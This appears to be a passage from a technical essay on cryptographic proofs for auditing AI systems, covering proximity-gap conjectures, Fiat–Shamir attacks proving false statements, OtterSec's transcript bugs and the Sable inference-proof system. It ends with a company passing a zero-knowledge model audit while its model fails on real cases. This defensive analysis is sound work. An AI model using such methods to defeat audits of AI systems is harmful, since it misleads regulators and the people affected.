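Even though collisions exist, a developer can still make a strong claim about its record of checkpoints. Anyone who opens the same position in the record in two different ways can produce a SHA-256 collision with 64 more hashes, and the developer can publish the full procedure for doing so. As of October 2026, nobody has published a collision for the full SHA-256, and published attacks work only on versions with fewer steps. If the auditor supplied a random salt, collisions found before then are practically useless.

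This claim is about what people know, so it needs a date. It also relies on published knowledge, so a government or company with a secret method for finding collisions could break the commitment, and nobody else would notice until someone found two conflicting openings.

Bernstein and Lange object that such a claim still does not define what it means for a fixed function to be collision resistant. Rogaway's theorems connect one kind of ignorance to another, but they don't tell a user how secure SHA-256 is. Rogaway replies that concrete security never divides schemes into secure and insecure. That is true, but for a keyed scheme the definition at least gives a meaningful number for each attacker, while for SHA-256 the number is 1 once the attacker has time to print two short strings.

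Many theorists would insist on a real key. Freitag and colleagues report a widespread view that security definitions should include non-uniform attackers, which may contain any stored information about the system, however hard it was to find. Such definitions cover attacks designed for one particular system, preparation that takes a lot of computation, and methods that nobody has discovered yet. They also make it easier to prove that a scheme stays secure as part of a larger system. Freitag and colleagues accept that these definitions may be overly cautious and include unrealistic attackers.

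*Another look at non-uniformity* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) takes the opposite view and calls such attackers "unnatural and undesirable" in security reductions meant for practice. The subject was contentious enough that referees for three major cryptography conferences wrote negative reports on Bernstein and Lange's paper. Koblitz and Menezes link to those reports from their article's page. An auditor does not have to settle this dispute, because sending a random salt before each commitment satisfies the theorists' demand for a key, and the developer can still publish the explicit procedure for everyone else.

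## Should security that rests on an unproven conjecture be counted?

Many succinct proofs depend on an unproven claim about polynomials, in addition to the unproven collision resistance of SHA-256. Designers can avoid relying on the polynomial claim if they accept proofs about twice as long. Many chose the shorter proofs and stated a security level that was correct only if the claim held. In November 2025 several groups of mathematicians showed that the strongest versions of the claim are false.

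### Testing whether a table is close to a polynomial

These proofs are hash-based, so the prover commits to its data with Merkle trees and needs no elliptic curves. Suppose the intermediate values of a computation fill a column of k = 2^18 entries, about 262,000. Exactly one polynomial of degree below k passes through them. The prover evaluates this polynomial at n = 2^20 points and commits to the resulting table, which is four times as long as the column. All the arithmetic is done in a finite field with q elements.

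This encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, and the ratio k/n, here 1/4, is its rate. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at fewer than k points, so their tables differ in more than three quarters of the positions.

The verifier's other checks work only if the table comes from such a polynomial. Otherwise a cheating prover could choose each value separately to satisfy the equation the verifier tests at that position. A few random samples cannot rule out a handful of altered values, so the verifier checks only that the table is close to the table of such a polynomial. The distance between two tables is the fraction of positions where they differ.

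Most systems use a test called FRI, which repeatedly halves the problem:

1. The prover commits to the table of a polynomial f.
2. The verifier sends a random field element z, the challenge.
3. The prover separates the even and odd powers of f and adds z times the odd part to the even part. For 5 + 3x + 2x² + 7x³ the parts are 5 + 2y and 3 + 7y, where y stands for x². If z is 4, they combine into 17 + 30y. The prover commits to the table of this new polynomial, which has half as many coefficients and half as many points.
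4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 until only a constant remains, after 18 rounds in this example. The prover sends the constant.
5. The verifier picks a random point x, and the prover opens the first table at x and −x. From these two values the verifier calculates what the second table should contain at x², checks it, and continues in the same way down to the constant.

Step 5 is one query, and the verifier repeats it many times. In a simple implementation, each query adds about 6.6 kilobytes of Merkle openings to the proof, though practical systems can reduce this.

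### Bits per query

The security analysis depends on an assumed distance θ. If the prover's table is within θ of a polynomial, the verifier can treat the prover as committed to that polynomial, and the other checks will detect an incorrect one. If the table is farther than θ from every polynomial, each query should detect this with probability at least θ. The chance that t queries all miss is then at most (1 − θ)^t, so each query adds −log2(1 − θ) bits of security.

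A larger θ therefore makes the same program look more secure. But a table may be within θ of several polynomials at once, and a cheating prover can then wait for the verifier's challenge before choosing one.

At rate 1/4, any two polynomials are at least 0.75 apart, so no table can be within 0.375 of both. Distances below 0.375 are called the unique-decoding range. Up to the Johnson bound, 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5, a table provably has only a few polynomials nearby. The upper limit, called capacity, is 0.75, because a cheating prover can always fit a polynomial through any quarter of the table's entries. A query therefore misses the cheating with probability at least 1/4, whatever the verifier does.

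| Assumed distance | Bits per query | Queries for 100 bits | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (unique decoding) | 0.68 | 148 | 189 |
| 0.5 (Johnson bound) | 1 | 100 | 128 |
| 0.75 (capacity) | 2 | 50 | 64 |

At 6.6 kilobytes per query, 100 bits cost about 980, 660 or 330 kilobytes.

These counts leave out the chance that the halving step helps the cheat. The even and odd parts of a bad table might both be far from any polynomial but still combine into something close to one for some values of the challenge z. A code has a proximity gap up to distance θ if this can happen for only a few values of z. If it happens for more than a certain number of values, both parts must already have been close to polynomials, agreeing with them at the same positions.

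*On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of lucky challenges grows at most in proportion to n at any fixed distance below the Johnson bound. The previous theorem allowed growth in proportion to n². The paper gives n = 2^20 and q = 2^120 as typical sizes. Ignoring constants, the new proof lowers the bound on the chance of a lucky challenge from n²/q = 2^-80 to n/q = 2^-100, which adds about 20 proven bits to this term without any change to the software.

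The constants are large, however, and grow quickly near the Johnson bound. At rate 1/4 with a 120-bit field, the formula gives a chance of about 2^-89 of a lucky challenge in one halving step for an assumed distance of 0.417, which requires 129 queries for 100 bits. At a distance of 0.49, the system needs only 103 queries, but the chance rises to about 2^-74, so 100 proven bits would require a field of about 146 bits. In the unique-decoding range, the system needs 148 queries, but the chance is only about 2^-101, so this setting has the best proven security of the three with a 120-bit field.

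### The conjecture and its refutation

Until 2025, the best known attack on these proofs was to choose a polynomial that matches a quarter of the entries, which succeeds if the verifier queries only those entries. StarkWare, which develops such proofs, had described this attack in its documentation for a simplified "toy problem". Many teams calculated the security level of their own systems from the attack's success rate, which gave them 2 bits per query at rate 1/4.

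A 2020 conjecture supported this choice. It held that proximity gaps extend almost to capacity, and that at a distance η below capacity the number of lucky challenges is at most a fixed polynomial in n and 1/η. Refutations of the conjecture differ in which codes they cover and how far below capacity they apply.

Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen refuted the 2020 version using codes whose rate shrinks towards zero as the table grows. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures that extend to capacity: the one from 2020, a stronger one behind WHIR (a newer alternative to FRI), and a third, that few polynomials lie near any table. They note that existing results already showed the third to be false.

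A counting argument shows why θ cannot reach capacity exactly. As θ grows, more tables lie within distance θ of a given polynomial's table. Eventually these neighbourhoods overlap so heavily that an average table has an enormous number of polynomials within that distance. For long tables this happens once θ + H(θ)/log2 q exceeds 1 minus the rate, where H(θ) = −θ·log2 θ − (1 − θ)·log2(1 − θ). At rate 1/4 the limit is about 0.743 for a 120-bit field, which raises the number of queries from 50 to 51. For a 31-bit field the limit is about 0.723, which requires 55 queries.

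Ben-Sasson and colleagues refuted a weaker conjecture, which allowed the number of lucky challenges to depend on η in any way as long as it was polynomial in n. For each power n^τ, they constructed codes with nearly n^τ lucky challenges at a fixed distance below capacity. With τ = 2, the code has rate 1/16 and the failure occurs exactly at the Johnson bound. The number of lucky challenges therefore jumps from about n to nearly n² at that bound, so the proven range for rate 1/16 cannot be extended without a much larger error.

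The construction uses codes over fields where 1 + 1 = 0, and the field has only about n^τ elements, so almost every challenge is lucky. With n = 2^20 points, a 120-bit field has n^6 elements, and the construction would need a rate of about 1/256, far below the 1/4 in the example.

Most practical interest is in fields built from large primes, where the evidence was weaker at first. For a field of about 2^124 elements and a rate just under one half, Ben-Sasson and colleagues found a pair of tables that are at least 0.504 from the code but that every challenge brings to within 0.5 of it. This would give a cheat an advantage of roughly one bit over 100 queries. In April 2026, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) refuted the 2020 conjecture for prime fields with the kind of evaluation points that FRI uses. The counterexample lies below capacity by an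 amount proportional to 1/log n. This margin shrinks as the table grows, so the result does not rule out a proximity gap at a fixed distance below capacity.

Much of the range between the Johnson bound and capacity therefore remains open. Crites and Stewart propose minimal changes to the conjectures that stop at the counting limit instead of capacity. Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggest that their version may still hold for prime fields, perhaps even with a number of lucky challenges proportional to n. If a proximity gap held up to 0.70 at rate 1/4, for example, each query would give 1.74 bits of security, so 58 queries would give 100 bits.

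A proof is unlikely to come quickly. Both teams showed that a sufficiently strong proximity gap beyond the Johnson bound would also limit how many polynomials can lie near a table. Coding theorists have worked on that problem, called list decoding, for much longer and have not solved it for the codes in use. For codes with randomly chosen evaluation points, mathematicians have proved that the gap extends almost to capacity, but FRI needs regularly spaced points so that x and −x are both available. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a prize of nominally one million dollars for settling the question. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the problems involved.

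### Did deployed systems become attackable?

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also found a better attack on the toy problem. In that problem, the verifier picks a random point and a random value, and the prover must show that its committed polynomial takes that value at that point. A cheating prover commits to a table with at least q polynomials close to it. With probability at least 1/(2n), or about 1 in two million for n = 2^20, one of them takes the required value, and the prover can continue with that polynomial. A larger field does not reduce this probability. The attack is better than the earlier one only if such tables exist at a distance well below capacity.

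In *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, Fenzi and Sanso (2025) describe what they call strong attacks in the regimes that practical systems use. Many provers save time by keeping their tables in a small field and drawing only the challenges from a larger one. The small field then determines how many polynomials lie near a table, and the attacks follow from known lower bounds on that number. The counting limit for a 31-bit field gives a system with 50 queries at rate 1/4 at most about 92 bits of security, even if its designers claimed 100.

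Such systems are weaker than their designers stated, but no forged proof from a deployed system is known. The theorems show that suitable polynomials exist, which is enough to refute a guarantee against provers with unlimited computing power. A real attacker also has to find the right polynomial after seeing the challenge, and nobody knows an efficient general method for doing so beyond the Johnson bound.

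Estimates of the damage vary. *Proximity Gaps*, a post by the auditing company zkSecurity, which reviews such systems, calculates that moving to the nearest settings that nobody has refuted makes proofs at most 2 to 3 percent larger. Kadianakis (2025) writes in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, an Ethereum Foundation post, that an advertised 100 bits "might actually be 80", but gives no derivation.

An AI system's exposure depends on how the prover commits to its data. NanoZK and zkLLMPoT use elliptic curves and do not rely on proximity gaps. The path test by Anchuri and colleagues doesn't either, because it uses a Merkle tree but no error-correcting code. Most zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary piece of software ran correctly, do rely on them. Ben-Sasson and colleagues list a dozen projects that use FRI, including RISC Zero, SP1 and OpenVM. A zkVM could be used to prove that a language model's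 inference code ran correctly, and the Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security overview* mentions provable AI inference as a market that zkVM teams are looking at. Such a proof can be no more secure than the zkVM. A customer can check for the dependency by asking whether the system uses FRI, WHIR or a related protocol such as STIR or Basefold.

### The case for conjectured bits and the case against

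People who accept conjectured bits can point out that the rest of the proof's security also rests on conjectures, namely that collisions are hard to find and that a hash function can safely stand in for the verifier's random choices. If a prover uses Poseidon for its Merkle trees, someone may well break Poseidon before anyone refutes the conjecture about polynomials. That conjecture is also the kind of assumption Goldreich recommends, a short mathematical statement that anyone can try to refute.

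zkSecurity estimates that moving from the old conjecture to the proven range roughly doubles the proof size and the verifier's time but leaves the prover's time almost unchanged. This is consistent with the increase from 50 queries to 100. A designer can instead keep the proof short by giving the prover more work. At rate 1/16, the Johnson bound is 0.75, so each query provides 2 proven bits and 50 queries are enough, but the table is four times as long. The smallest correction to the old conjecture adds an overhead of only 2 to 3 percent, so the conjecture was arguably a good approximation.

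The comparison with SHA-256 has limits, though. Published collision attacks on SHA-256 work only on versions with fewer than its full 64 steps, which leaves users a safety margin. The capacity setting had no margin, because it was based on the assumption that the most obvious attack was the best possible one, so any better attack would reduce the stated security. The conjecture had also received far less attention than SHA-256. It went unrefuted for five years, and then, by zkSecurity's count, six papers on it appeared within a week, three of which contained refutations.

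A better reason to treat the two differently is that users of SHA-256 have no proven substitute, while users of FRI can get one by adding queries. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a forgery would do. Kadianakis argues that someone who could forge proofs for Ethereum could create tokens from nothing, so the security margin is not negotiable. For an AI developer, it also matters how long people rely on a proof. A blockchain can add queries starting with its next block, but a regulator who holds a three-year-old proof about a training run can strengthen it only if the developer still has the data and is willing to generate the proof again.

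Conjectured bits are useful information, but they should be reported separately from proven bits. In 2024, a developer could advertise 100 bits of security for a system with 50 queries at rate 1/4. Those queries now give at most 92 to 98 conjectured bits, depending on the field, and fewer than 50 proven bits. A regulator who saw only "100-bit security" could not tell whether that security was proven or conjectured.

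### Ethereum's deadlines

The Ethereum Foundation wants computers on its network to check a short proof of each block of transactions instead of repeating all the work. The Foundation's *realtime proving* (July 2025) set a target of 128 bits of security, accepted 100 for the first months, and left stricter rules on conjectures for later. After the refutations, the Foundation asked for proven bits of security. Kadianakis announced three milestones in December 2025. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the last one from the end of 2026 to early December.

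| Deadline | Proven security | Largest proof | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | | | Add the system's parameters to soundcalc |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Describe how the system's parts fit together |
| Early December 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Argue that the whole system is sound |

The size limits make this difficult, because 128 queries would take up about 845 kilobytes in the earlier example. Teams can reduce this with recursion, in which the prover makes a second, shorter proof that it has checked the first one. Kadianakis also recommends WHIR and some "grinding", which increases the computation needed for each attempt at cheating by forcing the prover to do a fixed amount of hashing before it learns the queries. Recursion adds a risk, because each team connects its many proofs differently and an error in a connection could cause the verifier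 to accept a false statement, so the last two milestones require documentation of the whole structure.

The Ethereum Foundation measures compliance using its own calculator, *soundcalc*. The tool calculates a system's security from its field size, code rate and other parameters, both in the unique-decoding range and up to the Johnson bound. For reference, it adds a third number based on the old toy-problem conjecture. All three numbers are for the same program and differ only in what the analysis assumes. In February 2026 the Foundation extended the tool to lookups, the arguments that check values against a public table, because a proof is only as secure as its weakest component.

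Axiom, the company behind OpenVM, claimed the 100-bit level before the May deadline. On 10 February, Sun (2026) announced in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* that version 1.5.0 had provable 100-bit security on the company's proving service. It is unclear which other teams met the deadline. The 128-bit deadline was still a month away in early November.

OpenVM also shows that the calculated security level covers only the proving system. In July, *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reported that zkSecurity's AI auditor had found a critical bug in one of OpenVM's program libraries. A malicious prover could have forged the result of any pairing check, an elliptic-curve test that some signature schemes use. The bug was outside the proving system, so it did not affect the calculation of 100 bits. Version 1.6.0 fixed it.

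Ethereum does not depend on these proofs yet. A trial of OpenVM on an Ethereum test network had produced more than 36,000 block proofs by late October, but the validators still ran the software that executes transactions, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). Coin-Turk's *Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum’da hız yarışının bittiğini açıkladı* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said the same month that the race for speed was over and that teams should focus on security.

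On 3 November, Justin Drake announced the end-to-end formal verification of leanVM, a small zkVM that combines many signatures into one proof. 蕃新聞's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026) explains that this is a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. Such a proof would catch many programming errors, but it does not by itself prove that the system has any particular number of bits of security.

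### AI agents and a machine-checked bound

The Foundation is also trying to raise the proven figure through new mathematics. On 20 August 2026 it opened a public challenge, better.codes (Ethereum Foundation, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, 2026). Participants direct their own AI agents to prove a higher lower bound, in bits, on the soundness of koalaIRS12, a Reed–Solomon problem with fixed parameters from the survey by Arnon and colleagues.

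Each submission is a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One program confirms that the submitted theorem matches the required statement exactly, and Lean's kernel then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent or wait for an expert to read a long argument. Accepted proofs go into a public repository with credit to the participant and the AI model, so others can build on their lemmas and avoid approaches that have already failed.

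The target is 128 bits, and the announcement gives no starting score. A higher score would mean that systems with these parameters had been safer than anyone could prove, and their proven security would rise without any added queries. But the agents can reach 128 only if the bound is true, so the repository also collects impossibility results. These could show that part of the gap to 128 is a real weakness, which designers would have to fix by changing the parameters.

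## Can a real hash function supply the random challenges in a proof?

The analysis of FRI assumes that a verifier sends the prover a fresh random number after each commitment. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found the way to do without a live verifier that most deployed systems now use. In their method, now called the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes the random numbers itself with a hash function:

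1. The prover starts a transcript with the statement, for example the digests of the weights, the prompt and the answer, and adds its first commitment.
2. It hashes the transcript and treats the digest as the verifier's first challenge.
3. It adds its response to the transcript and hashes again to get the next challenge, and continues until the proof is complete.
4. Anyone who receives the file recomputes every challenge from the transcript and checks every response.

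The prover learns each challenge only after fixing the commitment that the challenge tests. If the prover then changes the commitment, the digest changes, and so does the challenge.

### Unlimited retries

A live verifier sees each failed attempt and can stop after the first, but a prover that computes its own challenges with a hash function can try repeatedly in private and publish only the attempt that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Qε, by the union bound. With an error of 2^-100 per attempt, a prover that makes 2^60 attempts therefore has a chance of at most 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. A thousand machines that each make ten billion attempts per second would need about 32 hours to make that many.

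An error of 2^-40 would be adequate with a live verifier. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, one of those machines could make 2^40 attempts in under two minutes and would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding.

Retries help a cheating prover even more when a proof spreads its security over many rounds. Suppose a proof has 100 rounds and the cheating prover survives each with probability one half. Against a live verifier, its chance of surviving all of them is 2^-100. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, it can vary something unimportant in its message until the challenge for that round suits it, which takes two tries on average, and then move on to the next round. It needs only about 200 hashes for the whole proof. Designers therefore need a small error in every round, a property called round-by-round soundness.

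### Sable's soundness theorem

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a bound of this kind for a complete language-model system, released in November 2026. The system proves that an integer-only transformer with committed weights produced a given answer, bit for bit, from a given prompt. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

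The proof uses about 510,000 challenges. If a live auditor sent each one over a connection with a 50-millisecond round trip, the waiting alone could take seven hours. Sable instead computes the challenges with BLAKE3.

The theorem concerns a false statement, meaning one that no weights matching the commitment would make true. A prover who evaluates the hash function at most Q times gets such a statement accepted with probability at most

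Q · 2^-103.4 + O(Q²/2^256).

The 2^-103.4 is the error of the weakest step, and the theorem does not multiply it by 510,000. Each hash evaluation yields at most one challenge, so the factor Q already counts every chance the prover gets. Solberg lists the errors of the steps separately:

| Step | Security in bits |
|---|---|
| Random positions that the verifier inspects | 103.4 |
| Checks that values appear in a public table | 103.9 |
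| Checks that the model's equations hold everywhere | 118.3 |
| One round of a sumcheck | 119.7 |
| Proximity gap | 163.6 |

The first two figures include grinding, here a small puzzle that the prover solves by trial and error. In each attempt, a cheat passes the verifier's inspection of 153 random positions with probability up to (√½ + 0.01)^153, or 2^-73.4. The puzzle makes each attempt take about 2^30 hashes. An honest prover solves it once, but a cheat must solve it again for every retry. With 2^60 hashes, a cheat can therefore make about 2^30 attempts, which give a total chance of success of up to 2^-43.4. Without the puzzle, the same number of hashes would allow 2^60 attempts and a chance of up to 2^-13.4, about 1 in 11,000.

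The last row uses the proven range for proximity gaps and no conjecture from the previous section. But Solberg combines several published techniques for that test and knows of no single theorem that covers the combination. The row has about 60 bits to spare, so a moderate loss in that row would not change the total.

The O(Q²/2^256) term is the chance of a hash collision in the Merkle trees. It is tiny beside the first term for any attacker the theorem says anything about:

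| Hash evaluations Q | First term | Collision term, ignoring its constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2^60 | 2^-43.4 | 2^-136 |
| 2^80 | 2^-23.4 | 2^-96 |
| 2^100 | 2^-3.4 | 2^-56 |

At 2^103.4 evaluations the first term reaches 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A digest longer than 256 bits would therefore not improve Sable's security.

The theorem also assumes that every committed weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, which the proof does not check. Sable calculates in a field with about 2^31 elements, where numbers that grow too large wrap around. If the weights are in range, its largest sums of products stay below 2^29. With larger weights, a sum could wrap around, and an equation that is false for ordinary integers could hold in the field. A prover could then change the computation and still pass.

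For a model with public weights, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published checkpoint and confirm the range. For a secret model, only the developer can compute the commitment, and the verifier distrusts the developer. Solberg proposes a separate range proof, made once per model, but nobody has built it yet. It would need about 33 billion table lookups, 5 percent as many as a single 16,384-token proof. Each proof also opens some of a secret model's encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct them all. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for open-weight models.

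### What a random oracle leaves out

Sable's theorem treats BLAKE3 as a random oracle, an imaginary hash function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern used the same assumption to prove the Fiat–Shamir transform secure for simple protocols. A prover learns nothing about a challenge until it queries the oracle, so the oracle is as good as a live verifier, except that the prover can retry with new inputs to get different challenges.

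BLAKE3 is a short public program. Sable feeds the transcript block by block through BLAKE3's inner function instead of using the standard hash, so each challenge takes less computation. Solberg argues that this is as good as a random oracle if the inner function is ideal. No real function is ideal in this sense, since a truly random function would have no short description.

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Boaz Barak, and later Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai, did the same for the Fiat–Shamir transform. But these researchers had designed their protocols to fail, and most people who built real systems ignored the results. In autumn 2023, a lecturer still told students, in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, that nobody knew of a natural example of such a failure.

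### A false statement with a valid proof

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, January 2025) presents such an example. It describes an attack on a standard way of using GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum.

GKR checks a computation written as a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications. The prover claims that the circuit has output y for some private input. The verifier encodes y as a polynomial, picks a random point r and asks about the polynomial's value there. The two then reduce the claim about this value to a claim about the layer below, and repeat this until they reach the input. GKR is fast because the prover commits only to its private input and not to the values in between.

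Suppose the output is two numbers and the prover lies about them. The true and false outputs then correspond to two different straight lines, which meet at no more than one point. In a field with 2^124 elements, a live verifier picks that point with probability at most 2^-124.

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, r is a hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment. A circuit can compute any function that fits in its layers, including this hash. Khovratovich and colleagues designed a circuit that computes r and adjusts its true output so that the two lines meet at r. The verifier then checks the claim at r, the one point where the false output gives the correct value. This leaves the prover with a true claim to prove, so it follows the rest of the protocol honestly and the verifier accepts with probability 1.

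For any hash function that a circuit can compute, a version of GKR with enough layers is open to the same kind of attack. The attack does not exploit a flaw in the hash function, so choosing another one would not help. The theorem about random oracles remains true, because a random oracle has no short description and so no circuit can contain it.

An auditor might reject a circuit that was built to compute its own challenge, so Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack. Given almost any circuit and any desired output, they can build a second circuit that computes the same function but has a valid proof for that output, even if the output is false. An auditor who tested the second circuit on every possible input would find nothing wrong. Its security depends on how it was written, which the writer can disguise. Forbidding circuits that contain the hash function isn't enough either, because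 a circuit that runs arbitrary programs can receive the hash function as part of its input.

### Whether AI proof systems meet the conditions

Khovratovich and colleagues say three features made their attack possible: the circuit can compute the hash and the commitment, the prover does not commit to the intermediate values, and a cheating prover can choose the circuit or supply a program to it. They know of no attack on protocols without these features, but warn that such protocols are not necessarily safe.

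The known attack does not appear to work against Sable. Sable uses GKR only to add up the fractions in its table lookups, and Khovratovich and colleagues say their attack does not seem to apply to simple, fixed circuits of this kind. Sable's prover also commits to the tensors of every layer before it learns the first challenge, and the verifier takes the circuit's digest from a public registry, never from the server that makes the proof.

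Other AI systems use GKR or close relatives for the network itself. Solberg describes zkCNN, which proves the outputs of image-recognition networks, as building on GKR, and lists zkLLM among systems based on sumcheck and GKR. For these systems, the risk depends largely on who designs the network. An ordinary published architecture has no component that computes a hash, and may have too few layers to do so. But the weights are harder to judge, because they are the prover's private data and suitable weights can make a network imitate logic gates. Khovratovich and colleagues do not examine neural networks, so it is an open question whether someone could hide the necessary calculation in a network that still works normally. This question matters more to a regulator who receives a custom-built model from a developer than to a customer who wants to know whether a cloud server ran a well-known model.

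Recursion, which Solberg hopes to use to shrink Sable's proofs, meets one of the conditions by design. Checking a 4,096-token proof involves about 4.2 million calls to BLAKE3's inner function, and the circuit for the second proof, which verifies that check, has to contain them all. No theorem about random oracles can cover such a circuit directly, because the circuit needs a short program for the hash and a random oracle has none. The 103.4 bits apply to the main proof and would not automatically carry over to a recursive one. The same is true of the recursive zkVM proofs that Ethereum's size limits encourage.

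*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extends the attack beyond GKR. Many modern systems automatically convert a user's program into a list of equations called R1CS. If the conversion is flexible enough, a cheat who controls the program can get a false statement accepted. Fenzi shows this for variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. In both, the prover commits to all the variables in the equations, so committing to the intermediate values is not always enough to prevent the attack.

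A zkVM that runs a developer's own inference program is close to Fenzi's setting. Sable resembles it less. Sable's transcript starts with a digest of the model's description, and the equations are generated from that description, but the server can't choose the description or rewrite the generator.

### Proposed repairs

In Fenzi's repair, the prover computes the first challenge from the finished equations instead of from the program that generates them. Fenzi proves that the resulting system is as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations that did not come from a program.

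Khovratovich and colleagues suggest preventing the circuit in GKR from computing the hash function, either by making the hash function more complicated or by limiting the circuit's depth. After they warned Polyhedra, which makes a GKR-based prover called Expander, the company introduced changes along these lines. Whether this makes GKR secure is an open question. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider the approach highly impractical because designers want simple hash functions and proof systems that can handle large circuits.

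Arnon and Yogev instead add a puzzle to the transform. The prover hashes the transcript to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the transcript together with the solution to get the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. To predict the challenge, a circuit would have to solve the puzzle itself, so the designers choose a puzzle that takes more steps to solve than the whole circuit has.

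Sable's puzzles would not serve this purpose. A prover can guess the answer to one of them with probability 2^-30, but Arnon and Yogev need a puzzle that nobody has more than a negligible chance of shortcutting. The puzzle would also have to be much longer, taking more than 2^39 steps, because Sable's record of a 16,384-token computation has about 6 × 10^11 values.

Arnon and Yogev test the idea in a model where the circuit can also query the random oracle. The attack on the ordinary transform works in this model, and they prove that their version resists it. Their proof covers only protocols with one challenge, and they leave longer ones for future work. They also caution that an attacker might still exploit the structure of a real hash function in a way the model does not capture.

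### Contrived examples or a doubtful model?

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) finds the result exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks to follow. He calls the new cases "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" than the old ones. He accepts that nobody can now give a general security proof for the Fiat-Shamir transform.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer and longtime critic of the random oracle model, is more worried about it. His blog series *How to prove false statements?* treats it as an open question whether any guarantee survives once a real hash function replaces the oracle. Green admits that the basic attack proves only a silly statement about a silly circuit, but warns that researchers can sometimes expand a useless weakness into a serious one. Yogev went further, telling Quanta Magazine in an interview that the attack "could be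 easily used to actually steal money" (excerpted in Hasnain, 2025).

Schneier's view fits the case where an honest party chooses the computation and a dishonest one only runs it, because nobody has reported a natural computation that happens to predict its own challenges. It fits less well when the suspected cheat writes the circuit, because they could hide the extended attack in one that behaves normally. A verifier can move from the second case to the first by requiring a published circuit that public software generates from a published architecture. This is easier for a language model than for an arbitrary program, because most language models use a few standard types of layer.

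Green's objection is harder to answer because it also applies to systems that nobody knows how to attack. "103.4 bits in the random oracle model" is a theorem about Sable with an imaginary hash function. The claim that Sable has 103.4 bits of security with BLAKE3 rests on cryptanalysts' failure to find a better attack. The collision strength of SHA-256 rests on the same kind of evidence, but more people have tried to break SHA-256.

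### Six systems that hashed too little

The GKR attack works even if the prover hashes everything it should. Much more commonly, programmers leave something out of the hash. In March 2026, *Unfaithful Claims*, by the security company OtterSec, reported this error in six proof systems. Each system left some of the claimed values out of the transcript when it computed the challenges.

| System | Values left out of the transcript | Fixed |
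|---|---|---|
| Jolt | claimed values of the polynomials being checked | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | totals for the table lookups | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | program inputs and outputs, final registers | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | totals for memory accesses and lookups | 5 March 2026 |

A prover could compute the challenges first and then choose the values missing from the hash. The verifier's equations were often linear in those values, so the prover could make a false claim pass with simple algebra. OtterSec turned two of the bugs into a public contest in which participants had to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

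Ceno and Expander are based on GKR, but the error is unrelated to GKR. Expander's developers had already responded to the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues when OtterSec found that Expander did not hash the public inputs. More queries or a longer digest would not have helped, and each repair took only a line or two of code.

OtterSec blames these omissions on how people write and test the systems. Research papers usually describe the version with a live verifier, in which the statement is fixed from the start, and leave the programmer to decide what to hash. In a system with many layers, each layer's programmer may assume that another layer has already hashed a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to skip values that seem safe to omit. Ordinary tests rarely catch the omission because they run an honest prover, whose proofs are valid either way.

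One remedy is a software library that automatically adds each of the prover's messages to the transcript. Binius64 already worked largely this way. But the public inputs and outputs reached its verifier separately from the prover's messages, so they stayed out of the transcript.

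## Is the statement that was proved the claim that people rely on?

The errors OtterSec reported let a prover get false statements accepted. An audit can also mislead people when the proof is sound and the statement is true, because the statement may cover less than they assume.

Suppose an insurance company uses a secret model to approve or deny claims, and a regulator wants to know whether the model is accurate. The regulator supplies 1,000 past claims with the correct decisions. The company commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge that the model gets at least 95 percent of them right. Later, each customer receives a proof that the same committed model decided their claim. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can pass such an audit with a model that is wrong about most real cases, without forging any proof.

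### Passing the audit and failing in use

The regulator's proof concerns only those 1,000 claims. The statement that was proved contains the commitment and the audit data, so the soundness error does not cover any other claims. A company that sees the data before it commits can build a model that handles the 1,000 claims correctly and treats all others however the company likes.

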